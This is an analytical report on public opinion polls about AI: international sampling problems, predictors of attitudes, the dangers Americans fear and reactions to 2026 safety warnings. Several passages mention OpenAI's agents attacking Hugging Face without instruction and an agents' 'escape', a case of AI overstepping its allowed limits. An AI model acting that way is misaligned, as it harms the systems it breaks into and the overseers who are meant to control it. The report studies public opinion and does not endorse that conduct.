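An online survey reaches only people who are online, which matters much more in Kenya than in Canada. For Google's 21-country survey, Ipsos recruited respondents in 20 of the countries from its own online panels, from partners' panels and through river sampling, which invites people while they browse other websites (*Ipsos' Our Life With AI 2025 Topline (2026)*). In a middle-income country, people recruited in these ways tend to live in cities, have more schooling and use the internet a lot. Weighting the responses can't supply the missing opinions of people who are never online.

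People missing from online panels are probably less keen on AI than those who answer, since people who spend less time online tend to be more worried about it. An online panel of only near-constant internet users would have made Greece, one of the most worried countries in the world, look like one of the calmest.

Another problem with Google's survey is that Ipsos recruited Americans differently from everyone else. The American sample came from its randomly recruited KnowledgePanel, so it was fairly representative of adults, while people in the other 20 countries were volunteers. If volunteers are more comfortable with technology than the average adult, Americans would look less enthusiastic than people elsewhere even if opinions were the same in every country.

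Pew avoids much of this by telephoning people in countries where nearly everyone has a phone and visiting them at home in most of the others, so it can reach people who have never been online. But people may give more agreeable answers to an interviewer at their door than they would on a screen, and many don't answer at all. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 20% of people in both Turkey and Nigeria didn't answer the concerned-or-excited question, compared with 1% in the US. Excluding them raises the mainly concerned share from 24% to 30% in Nigeria and from 26% to about a third in Turkey, both still well below the American figure.

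Differences in sampling can't explain all of the contrast between the US and other countries. Pew interviewed people by telephone in South Korea, Japan and Germany, which are also rich countries, and a much smaller share of people there than in the US were mainly concerned about AI. Indians were also enthusiastic when Pew interviewed them face to face in 2019 and 2020, and 84.5% of those with a clear opinion called AI good for society. Sampling probably matters most in countries like Indonesia, where people are very excited about AI in online surveys, but in Pew's interviews 14% were mainly excited and 32% mainly concerned.

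### Answers from China

China is hard to compare with other countries because several of the best surveys leave it out. Pew didn't survey China in 2025, and neither of the large studies of individual attitudes in 20 or more countries includes it. The evidence on China comes mostly from online panels, where respondents were far more excited and much less nervous about AI than those in the US.

Chinese respondents may also hold back criticism. The government promotes AI and restricts public dissent, and people who doubt that a survey is anonymous have a reason to give the approved answer. Respondents should be most guarded on questions about the government, such as whether they trust it to regulate AI. They should be less guarded when Ipsos asks whether AI products make them nervous, since saying yes doesn't criticise anyone in power. Four in ten Chinese respondents did say they were nervous.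 In the seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese respondents also agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI needs regulation.

People in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan can criticise their governments freely, yet in 2019 and 2020 they were about as positive about AI as people in India and far more positive than Americans. Chinese enthusiasm for AI could therefore be largely genuine too, although being neighbours is a weak reason to expect similar opinions.

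Researchers could use a list experiment to measure how much people hold back. They would give half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only *how many* they agree with. The other half would get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as that the government can't be trusted to control AI. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody had to admit it. If only 10% agreed when asked directly, the 20-point gap would be a rough measure of self-censorship.

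### From countries to individuals

A correlation across 32 countries is weak evidence of what changes a person's mind, because there are only 32 data points and neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways. According to Stanford HAI, Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. Several of them also have high hopes for their economies, so data from these countries can't show whether trust or economic hope explains their optimism about AI.

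Studies that analyse each person's answers are better suited to the question. In a peer-reviewed study of this kind, Rice and Wu modelled whether a person called AI good or bad for society. Their model used the person's sex, age, education, religiousness, use of science news, view of science, and trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders.

Favourable views of AI were most strongly associated with favourable views of science and trust in institutions. For someone with a 50% chance of calling AI good, one more step of trust in all five institutions, on a four-step scale, was associated with a 62% chance. Viewing the effects of science one step more favourably, on a three-step scale, was associated with a 63% chance, and being a man instead of a woman with 60%. These differences are modest compared with the 41-point gap between India and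 France. Even if average trust were a full step higher in one country than in another, which would be a very large difference, trust alone would account for less than a third of a 41-point gap.

Trust in institutions had little or no detectable effect in three of the four economies most positive about AI (India, Taiwan and South Korea). It had a larger effect in the US and the largest in Japan. Among individual institutions, trust in business leaders was most strongly linked to opinion of AI, while trust in the military had no link. This is a reason to be careful with explanations that rely only on trust in government.

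The economy a person lived in explained 5% to 7% of the variation in opinion, so most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. National averages can still differ widely. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another of equal size called AI good, the 20-point gap would be large for a poll, but country would explain only 4% of the variation between individuals, because both countries would have many people on each side.

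*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a similar figure for the narrower subject of military AI. About 5% of the variation in support across nine countries lay between countries. Accounting for individuals' attitudes reduced the differences between countries by 48%, so about half of the national differences arose because some countries have more people who are optimistic about AI, favour military force or have confidence in the international order. But general optimism about AI itself needs explaining, so the result explains national differences on military AI better than those on AI as a whole.

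The newest and largest study, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the US, whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. About 12% of respondents had never heard of AI, and 57% of those who chose good or bad chose good. The best predictor of the answer was whether a person thought science and technology made the world better. It was the only characteristic that, in each of the 24 countries, ranked among the leading predictors in at least some versions of the analysis.

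Flanders and Nungsari grouped countries by their people's values and social position, and found that the link between enthusiasm for science and a favorable view of AI varied a great deal between groups. In the most secular and socially liberal group, which includes the US, Canada, Japan and Sweden, people who were one standard deviation keener on science than their compatriots were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. In a mixed group of ten countries, including Kenya, Malaysia and Peru, the difference was eight points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, they found no clear link.

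Those last four countries had the least faith in science of the three groups but the most favourable view of AI, with 66% calling it good, compared with 61% in the group that includes the US. Most of the evidence on individuals shows the opposite pattern, with greater faith in science linked to a more favourable view of AI. The 66% is high partly because it excludes people who hadn't heard of AI or had no opinion, who were especially numerous in Indonesia and Egypt. Translation may also matter. No one in Morocco or Singapore chose "not heard of AI", possibly because of how interviewers presented the question there.

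Trust in institutions was less consistently linked to views of AI than faith in science was. People who saw their institutions as competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably in the mixed group and in the group that includes the US. But once the researchers accounted for many other characteristics, confidence in government sometimes went with a less favourable view. They suggest that people who trust officials may expect them to keep AI under control, while people who think officials are corrupt or incompetent may hope that machines will do better. The survey included no question on whether people wanted AI to replace officials, so it can't show how common either attitude is.

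Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether patterns from other countries could predict opinion in a new one. They repeatedly built a model from 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the models correctly identified which was which about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from a country's own people were right 73% of the time. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the models built from other countries were either slightly more accurate than guessing or less accurate.

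## Which dangers Americans have in mind

People concerned about AI may be thinking of hackers, lost jobs or the end of humanity. The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll is the best guide to which fears are most common, because it asked about five dangers in the same way. The table shows the share of adults who saw a "high risk" of each, as reported by The Pulse of NH.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
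|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

"High risk" probably combines two answers, since *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, iDNES.cz's Czech account of the Washington Post's story on the poll, describes the same results as "high or very high" risk.

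Hacking clearly came first and extinction last. The three-point gap between jobs and decisions is small enough to be chance, especially if those questions went to only half of the sample, as several in the poll did. Hacking may have ranked first because of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. But without an earlier poll that used the same wording, it's impossible to tell whether the attack raised the figure.

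Democrats and Republicans differ most on inequality, by 30 points. Fear of it hardly varies with income, so the division seems to be more about politics than money. The parties are closer on whether people will lose the ability to decide for themselves, which isn't yet a familiar party issue.

### Dangers missing from the list

The October list left out privacy, false information and the environment. Privacy might have ranked near the top, since more voters in an April Fox News poll said AI hurts privacy (63%) than said it hurts job creation (56%).

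An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, from August 2025, used a different list of dangers. According to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 77% of adults worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, more than the 71% who were concerned about permanent job losses. Two-thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about the electricity AI needs. Political chaos might also have ranked above job losses in the October poll if it had been on that list.

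Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown quickly, partly because of data centres. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from Democrats, among whom the share rose from about half to about two-thirds. Only about three in ten adults were that concerned about air travel or meat production.

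### Jobs

In 2021, Pew found that job losses were one of the main reasons Americans were concerned about AI. By June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to McClain and Park. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

The share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, catching up with people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%). The share was lowest among those 65 and over (63%), most of whom have retired.

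Quinnipiac's telephone polls found a steeper rise to almost the same level. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting an increase fell from 13% to 7% (Quinnipiac University (2026)). Neither pollster asked how many jobs would be lost, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs in 20 years gives the same answer as someone who expects half to disappear.

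Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports the highest figure, with 84% of registered voters seeing AI as a threat to American workers. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) dates that poll to September 30–October 5. It's easier to call AI a threat than to predict that jobs will disappear, because a threat may never materialize. Comparing AI with other threats is more informative, because the poll used the same word for all of them. Fewer voters saw a threat in competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

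People are much less worried about their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier (Government Technology, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*). But in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of adults feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

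These two figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because many households depend on more than one job. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any given job causes worry, and that worries about different jobs are unrelated. In a household with two workers, the chance that at least one job causes worry is then

1 − 0.7² = 0.51

or about half. Real households vary, and some have no workers at all, but worry about a household should be well above worry about a single job.

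The same reasoning applies to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests fewer losses. But if a young adult knows 100 workers, and employers have replaced only three in every 1,000 workers with AI, the young adult has about a 26% chance of knowing at least one of them (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). So 27% could be roughly accurate even if such losses are rare. It could also be too high, since people who lose their jobs don't always know why.

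In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to give themselves more power. The Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, paid for a June survey of workers in which 67% expected AI to make the worker experience worse and 30% expected AI to make it better (Ipsos, 2026). The "worse" option mentioned both job losses and greater pressure to be productive, so the 67% may include people who worry about only one of these. Only 6% of the workers surveyed thought workers would get most or all of the benefit from AI in the workplace.

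In an October survey of over 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, people expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). That seems to conflict with the April Fox poll, in which more voters said AI hurts the national economy than said it helps. Perhaps some of the voters in the Fox poll were judging the economy by jobs, while the CivicScience respondents were judging it by output.

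In its September poll, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while age and party made little difference. The poll can't show whether fear for jobs makes people more pessimistic about AI in general, or whether people who already dislike AI are more likely to believe it will take jobs.

### Extinction

Estimates of the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Two further polls help explain this range. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. That poll finished in early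 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

| Poll | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media, September | Adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters, October | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
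| Quinnipiac University, September | Adults | Very concerned, on the same question as above | 38% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media, September | Adults | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| *The Argument*, in Jain, May–June | Registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media, September | Adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

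The Politico poll alone covers most of the range. The same people's answers to one question can be reported as 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on the cutoff a writer chooses. Differences in sampling can't explain that variation and probably explain little of the spread among the other polls.

Suppose that Dana, the bookkeeper, thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will wipe out humanity in her lifetime. She would tell Quinnipiac she was at least somewhat concerned, because one in twenty is a frightening chance of losing everyone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, she would agree that it could happen. But she would not call it likely, and she might hesitate to call it a "high risk". The same belief would put her in the majority in some polls and the minority in others.

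People can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely if it would be bad enough. Quinnipiac's wording also made concern easy to express, since it asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. The 73% is evidence that most Americans are uneasy about the possibility, but not that most expect it. The 38% who were *very* concerned are better evidence of strong worry, though they may not think extinction is likely either.

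The Reuters/Ipsos question used the word "could", so the 62% who agreed ranged from people who see a remote chance of disaster to people who are sure of it. The answer does show that most voters don't dismiss the idea as science fiction. Roughly the same share held that view in August 2025, and in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The 2023 wording was different, but the figures don't suggest that the agents' escape or the researchers' warnings persuaded many more people that catastrophe was possible.

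"High risk" and "likely" come closer to probability, although "high" is still relative. A 10% chance is low for rain but enormous for extinction, and some of the 33% may have had a risk of that size in mind. If Anthropic's Evan Hubinger meant only a little more than 10% by his estimate, he could sensibly call the risk high but would have to tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely. So people who don't call extinction likely may still worry about it.

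The best available estimate is that 27% of voters think extinction is more likely than not, which assumes they took "likely" to mean a chance above 50%. As reported, none of these questions included a date, so respondents could have been thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. A pollster could ask for the percentage chance of extinction by a given year, but people often say "50%" when they mean that they don't know.

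Americans on the left worry more about AI than those on the right, but the two groups differ less on the most extreme danger. In the Politico poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the shares were 34% on the right and 43% on the left. The gap was wider in an Economist poll that month about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

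### Misuse and loss of control

When Quinnipiac University asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

CBS News asked about misuse of AI and AI acting on its own separately, and found that most Americans worried about both, with misuse somewhat ahead. When people had to choose the greater concern two weeks later, a third chose AI acting on its own, but that figure leaves out those who worry about it and worry more about misuse.

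Misuse may rank first among the dangers Americans have in mind because it is easier to imagine. People have encountered scams and fake videos, and they know that governments spy on each other. In 2025, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Autonomous agents were a much less familiar danger before the summer of 2026.

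Hacking, the most widely feared danger in the October poll, belongs to both categories. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. The poll's wording, "AI hacking secure systems", covers both cases, and some of the 73% were probably thinking of the first and some of the second.

Others fear that people will willingly hand decisions over to AI. In August 2025, 48% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24% would allow it and 28% weren't sure. Birnbaum reports that a slight majority also opposed this in Quinnipiac's March poll, while 36% supported it. Here a machine takes over a decision that many people want a human to make, even though nobody has misused the system and it hasn't escaped.

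### What people hope for

Americans seem most hopeful about medicine. In its September poll, CBS News found optimism about medical discoveries and about AI making tasks easier, even though people thought AI created more problems than it solved overall. Quinnipiac also found in April 2025 that people expected AI to benefit medical advances (Quinnipiac University). In the May CBS poll, 71% said AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they were trying to make tasks easier.

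The October poll asked about four benefits of AI, but not medicine, so its results may make Americans look gloomier than a fuller list would. In the poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and 30% saw a big chance that the US would dominate in AI. Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats about both, by 13 and 16 points respectively.

Similar shares of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI (33%) and a big chance that it would make chores easier (34%). These figures don't show that Americans consider the two equally likely, because a small probability can count as a "high risk" when the outcome is terrible, but hardly as a "big chance". On jobs, the gap is too large for wording to explain. While 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 13% saw a big chance that it would create many, and 52% saw little or no chance of that.

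Poll results on schools vary more. In August 2025, 36% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI would improve education and 40% disagreed. In March 2026, nearly two-thirds told Quinnipiac that it would make education worse, and 27% expected an improvement. Attitudes may have soured between the two polls, but the difference may also reflect how many respondents were unsure, which was about a quarter in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and far fewer in Quinnipiac's.

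### The public's worries and the researchers'

Much of the public shares safety researchers' worry about misuse, and most people have some concern about AI escaping human control. About a third see a high risk of extinction, the outcome the Anthropic researchers stressed in September.

The biggest difference is over jobs. A system can do what its makers intend, pass every safety test and still put Dana's trainees out of work. But prominent people in the safety debate do talk about employment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that the possibility that AI could take people's jobs or threaten their health and safety was a more pressing concern than competition with China.

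Losing the ability to decide without AI is harder to classify. Some researchers would call it a gradual loss of human control, but a respondent could equally have had in mind someone who asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner. Among adults under 50, who use chatbots more than older people do, 67% saw a high risk of it, which is above the average.

The public's fears don't seem to come from ignorance of the technology. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that adults who knew more about what current AI can do were more likely to recognise the risks of advanced AI and to support stronger regulation. The institute campaigns on AI risks, so it has an interest in that result, but Quinnipiac similarly found that people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more often very concerned.

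Survey experiments have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. In October, a month after extinction was in the headlines, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of hacking or job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. A law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour would address the fear of hacking but not the fear of losing a job.

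## How the public has responded to safety warnings and calls to slow down

The warnings and incidents of summer 2026 don't seem to have changed American opinion of AI much. Most adults thought AI was moving too fast months before Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing its development, and about as many thought so afterwards. Most also distrust the leaders of AI companies, some of whom are now asking for the slowdown the public says it wants.

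### Opinion before and after the summer

To find out whether events changed opinion, pollsters have to ask an identically worded question before and after the events. Four poll questions come close to meeting this standard.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36% of adults, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 |
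| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac University) | 55% of adults, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters) | About 62% of voters, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | About 0 |
| The government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike (same polls) | 49% of voters, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | +8 |

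The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is small enough to be chance. The August figure may also already include any reaction to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure in July, so the change between the two rounds reflects only part of the summer. The main events between the rounds were the Anthropic researcher's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay.

Quinnipiac polled in March and September, before and after the summer. If September's margin of error was close to March's 3.3 points, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, and the true change in pessimism lies between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. That is fairly good evidence against a large rise. But the polls were six months apart, so worry could have eased in the spring and returned in the summer without showing up in these figures. The question is also about people's day-to-day lives, so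 someone frightened by the Hugging Face attack may still expect no more trouble than before from the chatbot she uses to write letters.

The October poll surveyed 3,526 registered voters after all of the main events and found no change in answers to the question about the future of humankind, the one closest to what the warnings were about. But because the question covers only what "could" happen, it would not detect a shift from seeing a small chance of disaster to seeing a large one.

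Opinion on military targeting did shift, with a rise of eight points that chance would rarely produce even if the 2025 poll had a margin of error of four points. According to Birnbaum, reports early in 2026 revealed that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Those reports are a more obvious possible cause than the safety warnings, because they bear much more directly on who should choose a target.

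YouGov gave a different impression in September, when its headline on a poll for *The Economist* said that concerns about AI "are rising quickly". That may well be true, but concern was already rising before the summer. Quinnipiac's figure for harm to daily life rose 11 points in the year to March. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Linking a rise in the Economist series to the summer's events would require a poll from just before July, and even then local fights over data centres could account for some of the rise.

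These repeated questions rule out a large swing against AI in general between spring and autumn, but they could easily have missed a rise of two or three points.

### Too fast, slower or stopped

In the three years before AI companies took up the idea of slowing AI development, polls found majorities in favour of it. In 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter AI rules. The poll found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

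In several 2026 polls, most Americans said AI was moving too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters told Fox News so in January, while 33% thought the pace was right. About two-thirds of adults told Pew the same in February, as did 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 8% said "too slow", and the Los Angeles Times reports that 27% said "about right".

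The four figures come from four different pollsters, so they can't show a trend. But they suggest that a majority of about six or seven in ten already existed in the winter.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. Some people who think AI is moving too fast may still not favor slowing it, either because they doubt that anyone can or because they haven't considered what a slowdown would involve.

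Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. The most popular was to slow down, with 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or had no opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, compared with the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to slow down or stop. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is lower mainly because more of its respondents gave no view. Among those who gave one, 81% thought a slowdown would be good, so the two polls agree fairly well about people who have an opinion.

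Support for stopping AI is much harder to determine. CBS News found in September that very few Americans thought AI should be stopped completely. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose a milder option, a halt only to powerful systems and only until they could be evaluated. Two polls sponsored by groups that want stricter rules asked about a similar pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, which included the option of banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted the previous autumn for the Future of Life Institute. It asked whether people supported or opposed several approaches, including an immediate pause until companies had proved safety.

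| Poll | What else people could choose | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette | Anything, since people judged each approach separately | Just under two-thirds |

The AI Policy Institute's two figures come from the same sample over the same two days, so a change in public mood can't explain the gap between 21% and 63%. A pause was the cautious choice when the only alternative was no regulation, but two-thirds of people chose binding rules when those were offered instead. The institute found the same pattern with a ban on local data centres, which 57% chose over data centres without AI rules and 38% chose over data centres with safeguards.

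Dana, the bookkeeper who thinks nobody checks new systems properly, would probably support a pause if a pollster asked only about that. If the pollster also offered a slowdown or mandatory testing, she would choose one of those instead, because either would address her worry and let her keep using her chatbot. A pause is probably the first choice of 20 to 30 percent of Americans, and a majority would probably accept one if they thought the alternative was doing nothing.

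### When caution has a price

Critics of these polls can fairly object that respondents give up nothing by favoring caution. Several pollsters have tried to address this by including a tradeoff in the question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a Gallup survey in which people chose between safety rules and speed. The survey was conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American technological competitiveness. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar result from an Axios Harris poll. Napolitan News (2026) in effect asked whether too little regulation or too much would be worse.

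| Poll | The cautious answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 86% would require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 9% oppose this |
| Vigers and Lall | 80% would keep rules for safety and data security, even if development is slower | 9% would develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules |
| Fox News | About 80% prefer a careful approach to manage risks | About 20% prefer rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
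| The Daily Beast | 77% want companies to get AI right, even if slowly | 23% want rapid progress despite mistakes |
| The Straits Times | 73% put safe and responsible development first | 23% put staying ahead of the world first |
| Napolitan News | 43% see limited regulation as the bigger risk | 33% see strict regulation that might let China lead as the bigger risk |

The phrase "even if it is slower" is a weak test, because the 64% who already think AI is developing too fast would count slower development as an advantage. The Quinnipiac, Gallup and Axios Harris questions present slower development as a drawback, but most respondents wouldn't see it as one.

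In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules even if that slowed AI development. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both. CBS News found the same combination in September, when most Americans wanted a slowdown and most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China.

Few people seem to hold both views because they think the US has a comfortable lead. Only 12% told Gallup that the US was moving ahead of other countries, while 34% said it was keeping pace and 22% said it was falling behind. Some may hope that other countries will slow down too, or expect safety rules to slow development very little, and many have probably never had to choose between the two.

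The Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos questions both mention foreign competition, and the cautious option still wins by 50 points or more. But the cautious wording is hard to object to ("careful" in one, "safely and responsibly" in the other), and neither question presents caution as a risk to the US lead. Napolitan's question does, and its cautious option wins by only ten points, with about a quarter of people choosing neither.

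The 40-point drop cannot be attributed to the mention of China alone, because Napolitan's question also described the regulation as strict and asked which risk was bigger, rather than what the government should do. A person could think that losing to China would be the greater disaster but still favor regulation because they consider that outcome unlikely. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask half the sample a question about safety rules and the other half the same question with one added sentence saying that China would take the lead.

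When people rate priorities separately rather than choose between them, competition with China ranks low. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. So the public doesn't seem to think that competing with China matters more than controlling AI, though its preference for caution is probably much weaker than the 86% to 9% split suggests.

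People can also overstate poll results when they repeat them. The Fox News question offered a "careful approach", which isn't necessarily a slow one. Fox's headline reported that voters said "go slow", and *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists 80% of voters as saying "go slow". That 80% would include someone who wanted a larger staff to do thorough testing without any delay.

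### Distrusted messengers

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Most voters already distrusted AI companies before the incidents. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 82% didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI rose from 73% in April 2025 to 76% in March 2026. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% over the same period.

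This puts leaders like Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in an odd position, since the public agrees with them about the pace of AI but doesn't trust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, and 77% wanted the companies to stop or slow down, as some of them now propose. At least 51% of adults must therefore have held both views.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little trust in AI leaders, and the leaders' own safety warnings might be part of the reason. The figure doesn't show how many Americans think the warnings are sincere, because people could interpret them differently and still report little trust. When a chief executive calls his own product dangerous, one person might find the warning more believable because it goes against his interest. Another might trust him less because he is still building the product. A third might see the warning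 as advertising, since only a very powerful product could be so dangerous.

There are respectable arguments for doubting AI companies' warnings. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI had worded its call for regulation very carefully, asking for rules on future systems above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. But OpenAI paused its own training in September, which is harder to dismiss as publicity because a company that pauses training gives up something of value.

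Pollsters seem to have often asked whether people trust AI companies, but rarely whether they believe the companies' warnings. A survey experiment could separate the two by showing everyone the same warning, attributing it at random to an AI company's chief executive, a university researcher or a senator, and asking how likely the danger is. If fewer people believed the warning when it was attributed to the executive, that would suggest distrust of AI companies makes their warnings less convincing.

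The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that the public might respond better to warnings from university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, who were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. A fifth of adults trusted no one. The people who knew least about what current AI can do differed from the rest in trusting company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

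In the Gallup survey, 72% of people wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. People could choose more than one option. Almost everyone (97%) thought AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 16% would let each company write its own.

Distrust of companies doesn't always mean trust in government. When Fox News asked voters in December who should oversee AI, 61% chose a government option: state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). The technology industry ranked first with 28%, but only because the question split government into three options. Even so, no single regulator had a clear mandate. CBS News similarly found that people wanted companies and government to share the job, and that more people saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it.

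### What safety messages do to an audience

Polls taken before and after a warning can't show how it affects the people who hear it, because not everyone hears it and other things happen at the same time. Experiments can measure that effect better, at least on a small scale.

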